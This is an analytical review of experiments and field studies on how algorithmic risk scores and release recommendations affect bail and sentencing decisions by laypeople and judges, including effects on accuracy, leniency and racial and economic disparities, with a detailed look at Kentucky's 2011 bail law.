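When Fogliato and colleagues turned participants' probability estimates into yes-or-no predictions at a 50% threshold, instead of using the participants' own yes-or-no answers, the false positive rate fell from 49.2% to 40.8% and the false negative rate rose from 32% to 40.4%. Accuracy hardly changed. An experimenter who collects only probabilities may therefore measure people's accuracy correctly but misjudge how lenient they are.

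### What happens when person and score disagree

An experiment in which the tool gave a yes-or-no prediction gives more direct evidence of ignored advice. For *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 people in the United States, about three quarters of whom had served on a jury. Each read 50 profiles from the Broward County data and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants then saw the tool's prediction, with a note that it is right for 68% of defendants, and answered again.

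Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the tool's 68%. The 7.6% understates how willing they were to follow the tool, because they had already agreed with it in 3,692 cases. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. In the other 50 changes, they switched away from an answer that matched the tool's.

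These counts make it possible to check whether people gave way in the right cases. Let $x$ be the number of disagreements in which the tool was right. Its overall lead over the participants has to come from the disagreements, so

$$x - (1458 - x) = (0.68 - 0.602) \times 5150 \approx 402,$$

which gives $x \approx 930$, or 64% of the disagreements. A change to a yes-or-no answer either corrects an error or creates one, and the rise of 1.4 points in accuracy implies that about 231 of the 390 changes were corrections. If participants had drawn lots to decide which 340 disagreements to give way on and which 50 agreements to abandon, they would have made about 232 corrections. They gained accuracy by moving towards a tool that is usually right, with no sign of skill in choosing when to do so.

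Participants' final answers differed from the advice more often when COMPAS had scored the case near the middle of its scale. The researchers take this to mean that people can sense when advice is weak, but participants had settled on most of their final answers before they saw any advice.

The paper also reports that advice had a stronger effect when the tool predicted no reoffending, which would mean it pushed people towards leniency. This seems to be because participants disagreed with those predictions more often. They predicted reoffending when the tool did not 1,149 times, but predicted no reoffending when the tool predicted it only 309 times. Advice reduced the first kind of disagreement by 18% and the second by 26%, so participants who disagreed with the tool were more likely to change their prediction when it predicted reoffending. The overall shift was towards leniency because the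 tool was more lenient than the participants.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people more responsive to the tool's advice. Telling them the outcome after every case had no discernible effect, even when the researchers ordered the cases so that the tool was mostly right at the start. Paying them for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made no difference either. Higher penalties for false positives or for false negatives changed which errors people made but not how they treated the advice. Only paying people to agree with the tool worked, roughly doubling how often they changed their answers.

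One of these payment schemes gave 10 pence for agreeing with the tool whatever happened, 50 pence for departing from it correctly, and a fine of 20 pence for departing wrongly. If $p$ is the chance that a departure is right, departing pays when

$$0.5p - 0.2(1-p) > 0.1,$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 43%. A participant who cared only about money should have departed slightly more often than one who cared only about being right. People followed the advice more anyway, so they seem to have responded to the fact that agreement earned money more than to the actual price of departing.

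A harsher version, which fined people 50 pence for wrongly departing from the score, produced the highest accuracy, 64.5%. The false positive rate fell from 34.8% to 29.6%, and the false negative rate stayed about the same. Each group had only 20 people, so differences of a few points may be chance. The improvement is plausible because the fine discourages people from ignoring a tool that is right more often than they are. But it works by bringing their predictions closer to the score's, so a court that used such pressure would get less of the independent judgement that judges are there to provide.

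### Explaining the score

Explanations are supposed to help with both failures, because someone who sees why a score is high may accept it when the reasons are good and reject it when they are not. Green and Chen found no gain in accuracy from a simple list of reasons. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested more elaborate explanations with 559 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person rated the risk of 30 defendants from the Broward County data on a scale from 0 to 10. The model's AUC was 0.68.

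Two of their formats used feature attribution, which lists the facts that pushed a defendant's score above or below the model's average. Participants saw either the full list or only the most influential fact in each direction. Two other formats used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the defendant that would have led the model to the opposite conclusion. If the model rates a 22-year-old man as high risk, a counterfactual might be the same man at 45. Each participant saw three counterfactuals. The diverse version could change any of the model's six facts, while the selective version could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

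| What participants saw | Average reward | Share of the score's advantage captured |
|---|---|---|
| Score without explanation | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score with complete list of factors | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score with most influential factors | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score with diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score with selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

Every group shown a score did better than people without one, but none matched the model's 0.80. None of the four explanations improved significantly on the score alone, and the average share captured was lower with each of them than with the score alone. Participants found most of the explanations moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not predict any better.

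Diverse counterfactuals seemed to help only when the model's score was a false positive or a false negative. In those cases, people who saw them predicted better than people who saw the score alone. Their average over all cases was no higher, so they seem to have lost about as much accuracy where the model was right. People who trusted the score less in every case would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the counterfactuals helped people recognise errors. The result could also be due to chance, since it was just under the 5% level and many formats and outcomes were tested.

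Ibrahim and colleagues found that people relied more on the model when it was more accurate on the defendants they saw, which contradicts Green and Chen's pretrial results. But this happened in every format, including the score alone, so explanations don't account for it.

Explanations might fail in experiments like these because participants had almost no private information. They again did best to copy the score, so an explanation could raise their accuracy only by persuading them to copy it more. A judge who has heard of a threat to a witness could use the same list differently, by checking that the threat isn't already in the score before she raises her estimate. Crowd workers also spent a median of only 10 seconds per assessment in the study by Fogliato and colleagues, which leaves little time to consider three imaginary defendants.

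The effect of presentation on racial disparities is also unsettled. In Green and Chen's experiment, people shown the plain score departed from it more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The Update condition cut the gap to 0.6 points. Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in how people responded to the score. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants, and that the gap was wider in the groups that saw explanations. One of their participants wrote of assuming the algorithm was racist and lowering its scores to compensate. Such beliefs may vary between samples and over time, so any single estimate of the disparity may be a poor guide to what judges do.

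### Warning people about the score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a warning to accompany algorithmic risk scores at sentencing. The warning is meant to keep judges from following wrong scores, but it applies to the tool in general, so a judge can't use it to identify which scores are wrong. At most, it can make her more sceptical of all of them.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested warnings of this kind on 878 American laypeople with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed people's estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings into plain language made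 essentially no difference, and neither did adding that the tool's predictions were not very accurate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had wondered whether participants in their earlier experiment gave the tool so little weight because they knew it was right only 68% of the time, but the later experiment counts somewhat against that explanation.

As in the Pennsylvania experiment, people's estimates changed but their yes-or-no answers mostly did not. The warning therefore reduced neither failure in their decisions, though it may have made them more modest about their predictions, which has some value.

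Real decisions may be even harder to influence by changing how judges see a risk estimate, because they rest partly on other factors, such as the gravity of the crime. A warning that a tool predicts rearrest poorly doesn't address those factors. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' answers with Pennsylvania judges' decisions. Among people convicted of drug offences, the judges had incarcerated 68% of those with felony charges and 21% of those with misdemeanour charges, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%).

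### The same pattern outside the courts

These results fit a much larger body of evidence. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% CI 0.07 to 0.39).

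That comparison is demanding because a combination that improves on people alone still counts as a loss if the AI system alone did better. In nearly every format that Green and Chen or Ibrahim and colleagues tried, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI system alone. A court that has ruled out using the score alone will care more about whether judges improve on their own earlier performance.

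Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI system, the two together did better than people alone, but when the system was better, the two together did worse than the system alone. Combinations showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the results. Still, the earlier recidivism experiments by Green and Chen and by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which fall outside the review's dates, fit this pattern. The task was a decision, the score was better than people were, and people using the score did worse than the score alone in every format.

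## Scores and the weight people give to risk: experiments with laypeople and judges

Participants in Green and Chen's earlier experiments only had to predict risk. A judge also weighs the risk against other considerations, such as the harm that jail does to a defendant and his family. A score could change how much weight she gives to risk, as well as how high she thinks the risk is. Her predictions could then improve while her decisions became harsher or less equal.

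### Perceived risk and sensitivity to risk

A simple rule separates the two effects. Let $D$ be the chance that someone detains a defendant and $r$ the risk that she perceives, in units of ten percentage points:

$$\ln\frac{D}{1-D} = a + b\,r.$$

The number $b$ measures her sensitivity to risk, since each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplies the odds of detention by $e^b$. $a$ sets how severe she is in general. Detention and release are equally likely when $r = -a/b$.

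Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, fitted this rule to laypeople's decisions. Without a score, $a$ was −2.74 and $b$ was 0.60, so a defendant with a perceived risk of 50% had a 56% chance of detention. If a score only lowered his perceived risk to 30%, that chance would fall to 28%. But among people who saw a score, $a$ was −3.88 and $b$ was 0.87, so his chance of detention would be 22%. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 60%, the chance of detention is 70% under the rule fitted without a score and 79% under the rule fitted with one.

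Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 83 law students passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment led the students to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Decisions alone can't show whether the students gave risk more weight, or gave it the usual weight after learning that one defendant was more dangerous than they had thought and the other less.

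### Asking different people to predict and to decide

To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know how risky decision-makers think each defendant is. Asking them would draw their attention to risk even if they saw no score, which would spoil the comparison. Green and Chen therefore had some participants predict risk and others make decisions. They analysed results from 2,140 people on Mechanical Turk, of whom 1,040 dealt with defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 with applications for government home improvement loans. In both settings, they randomly assigned participants to see a score or not, and to make either 40 predictions or 30 yes-or-no decisions. About three quarters made decisions.

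The instructions described risk and other considerations, such as a defendant's freedom or the value of lending to poorer households. The score was a percentage, with no recommendation. Green and Chen estimated the risk that decision-makers perceived by averaging about 18 predictions that other participants had made about the same person. They used predictions made with the score for decision-makers who saw it, and predictions made without it for those who did not.

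The score made pretrial predictions a little more accurate, raising the average reward from 0.72 to 0.75, and lowered the average perceived risk from 40.6% to 38.9%. Its effects were much larger in the loans setting, where the average reward rose from 0.75 to 0.83 and the average perceived risk of default fell from 38.5% to 24.3%.

The table gives the chance of detention or refusal that the fitted rules imply at the same level of perceived risk.

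| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan refusal, no score | Loan refusal, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the pretrial setting, each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. People shown the score were more lenient towards defendants whose perceived risk was below about 42% and harsher towards those above. The level of perceived risk at which detention became more likely than release hardly changed, going from 46% to 45%. In the loans setting, the score barely changed people's sensitivity to perceived risk, but they were harsher with it at every level of risk, and the point at which refusal became more likely than approval fell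 from 69% to 52%.

The loans result shows how a score can improve predictions without improving decisions. In Green and Chen's simulations, the fall in perceived risk would have cut refusals from 22.2% to 14.9% if people had kept their old rule. With the new rule, refusals rose to 23.2%. In the experiment itself, the refusal rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the share of decisions that matched what borrowers later did fell from 72.2% to 70.5%.

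### Whether people came to care more about risk

Green and Chen conclude that the scores made people more attentive to risk, but some of their own evidence suggests otherwise. Participants who had made decisions later divided 100 points among the aims that a judge or loan officer should pursue. Those who had seen the pretrial score gave 29.9 points to incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up) and 26.7 to freedom, compared with 30.9 and 25.8 among those who had not seen it. None of the differences was significant, and in both the pretrial and loan settings, people shown the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen take this to mean that participants didn't notice the change in their own behaviour, but one would also expect these results if participants' values had not changed.

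Another possible explanation for the pretrial result is that the score made participants agree more about risk. Predictions about the same defendant varied widely, with an average standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Suppose that every participant, with or without a score, detains exactly the defendants whose risk she puts above 45%. If individual estimates are normally distributed around the average with that spread, participants will detain a defendant with an average perceived risk of 60% about 75% of the time, and one at 30% about 25% of the time. If a shared score reduces the spread to 16 points, those rates become 83% and 17%. This closely resembles the pattern Green and Chen found, even though no participant has changed her threshold. They report the spread only as an average over both conditions, but the score probably reduced it, since many people in their first experiment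 simply copied the score.

Greater agreement can't explain why people became stricter about loans at every level of risk. The weak point of that finding is its assumption that deciders perceived the same risks as predictors. People asked for a percentage may give more weight to a displayed percentage than people asked for a yes or no. Green and Chen reply that the score would then have to push the two groups in opposite directions, because refusals rose for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell. But if the score had little effect on how often deciders refused loans overall, random variation alone would raise the refusal rate for about half of the applicants.

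The deciders did make some use of the score, since applicants whose perceived risk fell most also tended to get more favorable decisions. People may have used the score to compare applicants while still refusing roughly the share that felt right to them. Yes-or-no answers also moved much less than probability estimates in the Pennsylvania experiment. The applicant experiment therefore gives good evidence that improved predictions don't carry over directly to decisions, and weaker evidence that a score changes what people value.

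### The racial gap in detention

In the pretrial setting, showing participants the score reduced detention of both Black and white defendants, but more so for white defendants. Their average chance of detention fell from 38.7% to 35.9%, while that of Black defendants fell from 47.7% to 45.5%. Green and Chen report that the gap between the two groups widened from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. The averages above imply a smaller change, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, perhaps because they count every defendant equally, regardless of how many decisions participants made about each one.

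Green and Chen simulated decisions about 4,375 other defendants to isolate the effect of the changed rule. When the score changed only predictions, detention rates stayed the same for both races. When it also changed the rule, detention fell by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, widening the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The paper's abstract gives this 1.9-point increase as "1.9%", but the gap grew by about a third. The reported significance (p < 0.001) accounts for variation between simulation runs but not for uncertainty in the fitted rules, so the estimate is less certain than it looks.

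A rule that ties detention more steeply to perceived risk widens the racial gap even if people apply it identically to both races. With the score, the average perceived risk was 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. The new rule is harsher than the old one only above 42%, so both groups gained, but white defendants gained more because their average was further below that point. Green and Chen object that recorded risk partly reflects past discrimination, so a tool that ties detention more closely to risk would carry that discrimination forward without anyone having voted for it.

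In the simulation, the same change raised the share of correct pretrial decisions from 57.7% to 60.4%. False positives fell from 27.4% to 24.2% of all decisions, which implies that false negatives rose by about half a point. Some of the gain in accuracy came from leniency, since releasing the same number of extra defendants at random would have cut errors by about 1.1 points, compared with 2.7 in the simulation. Accuracy, leniency and the racial gap all increased, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much each of them matters.

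### Judges, poverty and a drug conviction

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a short written case about a defendant convicted of a drug offence. Each judge chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was randomly described as either relatively poor (a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree). Risk assessment information was also included or omitted at random. It was identical for both defendants and put their risk at moderate to high.

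Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the article, gives the probabilities of incarceration. The last two columns are calculated from those probabilities.

| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant | Gap (poor minus affluent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points | 52.7% |
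| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points | 52.8% |

The risk assessment raised the poor man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent man's by about as much, so the average did not change. A researcher who looked only at how often judges incarcerated people overall would have concluded that the assessment had no effect.

Skeem and colleagues attribute the reversal to how judges weigh blame and risk at sentencing. Poverty can make an offender seem less blameworthy, because hardship helps explain the crime, but it can also make him seem more likely to reoffend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges rate the poor man 40 for blame and 60 for risk, and the affluent man 60 for blame and 40 for risk. If blame counts for 70% of the decision and risk for 30%, the poor man scores 46 and the affluent man 54. If a risk assessment reverses the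 weights, the poor man scores 54 and the affluent man 46, even though the judges' ratings of both men have not changed.

They also suggest that stereotypes about poverty may have led judges to read the same risk information as a sign of greater danger in the poor labourer than in the affluent technician. Green and Chen point out that the experiment can't separate this from a change in the weight judges gave to risk, because the judges chose sentences but didn't estimate risk. The experiment does count against a third possibility, that judges simply moved their estimates towards the information in the file. If they had, judges who already thought the labourer riskier would have brought their estimates for the two men closer together, and the assessment should have helped him relative to the technician.

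Other experiments give each account some support. *Nudges for Judges* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2022) found that Minnesota judges imposed shorter hypothetical prison terms for a robbery after reading about the negative consequences of incarceration. This fits the idea that judges give more weight to whatever a file brings to their attention, though some may have learned something new about those consequences. The premise about blame is less certain. *Intersection of race and socio-economic status on criminal judgments* (Gilbert, Guinn and Reppucci) found, in experiments on juvenile defendants, that high socio-economic status increased blame for white defendants but reduced it for Black defendants. If judges think about adults in the same way, the reversal might not occur for Black defendants.

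McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked people who work in juvenile courts to estimate risk and make a decision. Their 309 participants, mostly probation officers with some judges and magistrates, read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers varied his race and his risk label, which ranged from low to very high. Participants given a higher label estimated a higher chance of reoffending, and those with higher estimates were more likely to favour sending him to a residential facility. But the label was not significantly related to that decision directly, and the boy's race made no difference to these results. People seem to have attached their own probabilities to words such as "high", which is a reason to take the perceived-risk account seriously. But everyone saw a label, so the experiment couldn't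 test whether seeing one changes how much weight people give to risk. The researchers also excluded 221 people who failed attention checks, and failures were more common in some versions of the case than in others, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

Chance is another possible explanation for the results of the sentencing experiment. If each version of the case went to about 85 judges, the 95% margin of error on the 30-point change in the gap is about 21 points either way. An effect is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. The claim that poverty softened judges' view of the crime depends on the 13.7-point gap without a risk assessment, which could be due to chance. The researchers had tentatively expected no interaction between wealth and risk assessment, so they developed their explanation after seeing the result.

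### What a written case can show

A vignette lets an experimenter change one fact and hold everything else constant, which no court can do with a real defendant. *Impact of Risk Assessment* used vignettes and tested judges, who have training and habits that laypeople lack. It is therefore good evidence that a risk assessment can change how judges treat rich and poor defendants in at least one kind of case.

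The experiment with judges can't show whether they became more accurate. The labourer and the technician were fictional, so there is no fact about whether either would have reoffended, and no way to tell which sentences were mistakes. Green and Chen could compare decisions with what real defendants and borrowers had done, but neither their participants nor the judges faced the consequences of their decisions. In a real case, a judge may later read about a new crime by a man she released, or see a man's family in the courtroom when she jails him.

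The size of the effect is also hard to generalize to real cases. Skeem and colleagues chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or incarceration, where a defendant's circumstances can matter most. They warn that the experiment may overestimate the effect, because real files are more detailed and judges meet the people involved. *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople* cites evidence that vignette studies predict courtroom decisions, but acknowledges that its materials are less detailed than real ones. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions. A modest average effect could still hide large shifts in opposite directions, as the average did for these 340 judges.

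## Kentucky: pretrial scores and release recommendations since 2011

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and recommended that judges release most defendants without money bail. Researchers have since compared hundreds of thousands of decisions from before and after the change. Unlike judges in studies with fictional defendants, Kentucky's judges were deciding whether to release real people, and voters could remove them if a release went wrong.

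### Bail by telephone

Kentucky has assessed defendants with a formula since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), by Alex Albright, an economist at the bank, describes the tool used in early 2011. It was a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which the state's pretrial agency had built by running a regression on its own court records. An officer answered yes-or-no questions about a defendant's past failures to appear, pending cases, current charge, address and means of support, and each answer could add points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

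The officer interviewed the defendant after booking and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard about the arrest and the defendant's record, and made a decision in a few minutes. The officer could choose whether to mention the risk level, but did not pass on the score behind it. A judge who heard "moderate" therefore couldn't tell whether the defendant had 6 points or 13.

House Bill 463 (HB 463) took effect on 8 June 2011. Legislators wanted to reverse a decade of growth in the jail and prison population, which had become a burden on the state budget. Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial (The Intercept, 2020). Officers now had to report the defendant's risk level during the telephone call. The law also recommended release without any payment, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It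 made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which in practice could be as short as "flight risk".

HB 463 did not change the points or the risk levels. Kentucky used the checklist until the end of June 2013, then replaced it with the Public Safety Assessment.

The recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of the cases in Albright's data fell below the high-risk cut-off of 14 points, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases before the law. Matching existing practice would have required a cut-off of 4 points, which the legislature could have chosen without changing the checklist or its predictions.

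### A rise of 4 points instead of 37

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was an early evaluation of Kentucky's 2011 law. Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions and their outcomes before and after the law. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, and many more defendants avoided money bail. But the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and failures to appear in court and pretrial crime also rose.

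Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, compared the rise in releases with what the law had recommended. Before the law, 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before trial. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, that share would have risen to 100%. It rose by 4 percentage points, to 67%, about a ninth of the possible gain.

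One reason is that judges kept overriding the recommendation. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation for the rest. Some judges followed it more than 70% of the time, and others almost never did.

The other reason is that many people who face money bail pay it and go home. Albright finds that about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail before the law, and that the law raised this share by about 15 percentage points. If 63% got out in total, then about 32 of every 69 defendants with money bail must have paid it. If the defendants whom the law spared from money bail had been typical of those 69, releases would have risen by about 8 points, because nearly half of the people spared would have got out anyway. Releases actually rose by 4 points, which suggests that judges mostly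 stopped requiring money from people who would have paid it. This calculation is rough because the two studies cover somewhat different cases, but it shows how a large change in bail-setting could have such a small effect on who was in jail.

Releases rose at first, but within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the law. Stevenson concluded that judges had returned to their old habits, though other changes could also have affected the rate. HB 463 was about 150 pages long, and it also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If that kept minor offenders out of jail, the defendants who still came before judges would have faced more serious charges on average. That could lower the release rate even if judges treated each kind of defendant as before. The change of tool in 2013 makes the later years even harder to interpret.

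Releasing more people usually leads to more missed court dates and arrests, so the increases in both don't show that judges chose worse. Some of the missed court dates may also have come from people who would have been released under money bail too, but who had no deposit to lose under lenient bail if they stayed away.

A later Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for minor offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut the total hours that arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance. These results may not hold for everyone whom HB 463 covered, but they suggest that leniency affects court attendance more than crime, at least in minor cases.

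### Where the racial gap came from

Kentucky's judges responded to the recommendation very differently from county to county. In 2018, 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without a financial condition, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. Nearly 60% of cases statewide still carried money bail when the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy published *Disparate Justice*.

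Such differences can open a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In a hypothetical state, two courts each have 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants.

| Court | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 90 | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| City | 50 | 50 | 30% | 35% |

Before the law, 30% of both white and Black defendants receive lenient bail. Afterwards, the share rises to 51% for white defendants and 39% for Black defendants, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap arises because white defendants are more likely to appear before the judges who follow the recommendation.

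White defendants benefited more from HB 463 than Black defendants did, partly because judges in whiter, more rural areas changed their bail-setting more. Once Stevenson allowed for the different trends in different regions, she found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. This means the law didn't lead courts within a region to favour white defendants more than they already had. The statewide gap remains, however, and it still affects Black defendants in cities where judges rarely follow the recommendation.

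In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges in whiter counties responded more to the recommendation, as in the invented state. But differences between counties can't explain all of the racial difference, because some remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same period. Judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar moderate-risk white defendant.

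These two findings on race are compatible. Stevenson asked whether the law changed the racial gap in detention, while Albright asked whether judges overrode the recommendation equally often for Black and white defendants. Albright also studied money bail, which many defendants pay, so judges can demand it from more Black defendants at moderate risk without much change in the overall racial gap in detention.

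Albright suggests that judges may take the same risk level to mean more danger when the defendant is Black. The checklist's "moderate" level was broad enough to allow this, since it covered everyone from 6 to 13 points. In the later paper, Albright found that judges were about equally lenient to moderate-risk defendants across that range, so they probably couldn't tell who was near the top of it. A judge who has to guess may rely on a stereotype. Laypeople in Green and Chen's first experiment saw an exact percentage, but they also tended to raise their predictions more for Black defendants when the score was higher than people's unaided predictions.

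Judges might have had other reasons. They hear details of the alleged offence by telephone that the risk score leaves out, and those details may have differed on average between Black and white defendants with similar scores. A judge could also predict the same risk for both but expect harsher criticism if the Black defendant offended. Stevenson and Doleac raise the possibility of such bias among the public and the media. Researchers can't identify the judge's reason from the choice of bail alone. To find out whether the extra overrides were mistakes, they would have to know how the defendants behaved on release, or would have behaved if released.

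### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson evaluated HB 463 as a whole. In June 2011, judges who had ignored risk levels before the law began receiving both a prediction and a recommendation about how to act on it. Albright later studied the effect of the recommendation alone. Kentucky is unusually well suited to this because many judges there already knew the risk level before the law, while courts in most places introduce scores and recommendations together.

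Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions made by district judges between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, a period in which the points system did not change. Albright excluded cases involving offences that police were supposed to handle by citation after HB 463, so that the change in policing would not distort the comparison.

The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, since the law recommended nothing for them. If something else had made judges more lenient in June 2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. The rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, an increase of about 50% on the earlier rate of 31%. The gap between the two groups' rates had not been widening before the law, although the data cover less than three months of that period.

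This comparison puts defendants with no criminal record in one group and those with long records in the other, and the law might have affected the two groups differently for reasons other than the recommendation. A closer comparison includes only defendants just above and just below the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 are almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 received a lenient recommendation.

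Even that difference is not all due to the recommendation. The defendant with 13 points also had a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one. Because of how the checklist awarded points, about 60% of people just above the cut-off had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. The table shows how many percentage points more often defendants just below each boundary received lenient bail.

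| Boundary | Before HB 463 | After HB 463 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges granted lenient bail to about 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of almost 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

The remaining difficulty is that some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law. For them, the new gap at 14 points would combine the effect of the recommendation with the effect of hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time. The boundary between low and moderate risk helps here. The law made the same recommendation on both sides of it, so only the label changes. If judges heard the level in a share $\omega$ of cases before the law and in all cases afterwards, the earlier gap should be $\omega$ times the later one:

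$$7.9 = \omega \times 9.9, \qquad \omega \approx 0.80.$$

So judges apparently heard the level in about 80% of cases even when it was optional. Let $R$ be the effect of the recommendation and $L$ the effect of the moderate label instead of the high one. The 6.2-point change includes all of $R$, plus $L$ in the 20% of cases where the label was new:

$$R = 6.2 - 0.20\,L.$$

The 6.5-point gap before the law was the sum of $0.80\,L$ and the effect of the difference in felony convictions. If more felony convictions make judges stricter or make no difference, $L$ is at most $6.5/0.80$, or 8.1. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright's headline finding, that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 30–40% for marginal cases, comes from this range.

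How much does this depend on the 80%? The 2.0-point change behind it could be chance, so the true share might be anything from all cases to well under 80%. For any share $\omega$, the same steps give a lower limit of

$$R \geq 6.2 - 6.5 \times \frac{1-\omega}{\omega}.$$

If judges had heard the level in 65% of cases, the lower limit is 2.7 points, and it reaches zero at about half of cases. The finding that the recommendation mattered can therefore still hold if the 80% figure is fairly far off, but not if the true share was 30%, the bottom of Albright's range. The 6.5-point estimate is also noisy because the period before the law was short.

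Albright's last test covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points, whom any judge would recognise as low-risk. A judge learns little from being told that such a person is low-risk. Even so, the share of this group given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together with the comparison at the cut-off, this is strong evidence that the recommendation affected bail decisions in a way that the risk level alone did not.

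### Blame, habit and the force of law

Judges know that newspapers may report a crime committed by a defendant they released, but will never report that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Albright argues that a recommendation to release protects judges from some of the blame if the release goes wrong, because they can say they followed it.

In Albright's model, $p$ is the chance that a defendant commits misconduct on lenient bail, and $c_m$ is what that would cost the judge. Money bail leaves the defendant in jail with probability $d$, which costs the judge $c_d$. If he pays and then offends, she escapes blame, because demanding money looks like the right decision. She chooses lenient bail when

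$$p\,c_m < d\,c_d, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{d\,c_d}{c_m}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of defendants can't pay ($d = 0.5$), and that the judge gives a visible mistake four times the weight of a detention. She will grant lenient bail to anyone whose risk she puts below 12.5%. If the recommendation lowers that weight to 2.5 times, the limit rises to 20%. She now grants lenient bail to a man whose risk she puts at 15%, although her estimate hasn't changed.

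The alternative explanation in Albright's paper is that a recommendation only gives judges information about risk. If so, it should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. It did affect them, so Albright favours the blame explanation. Stevenson and Doleac had made a similar suggestion in 2018, writing that risk scores could in theory give judges "political cover" for leniency they already preferred.

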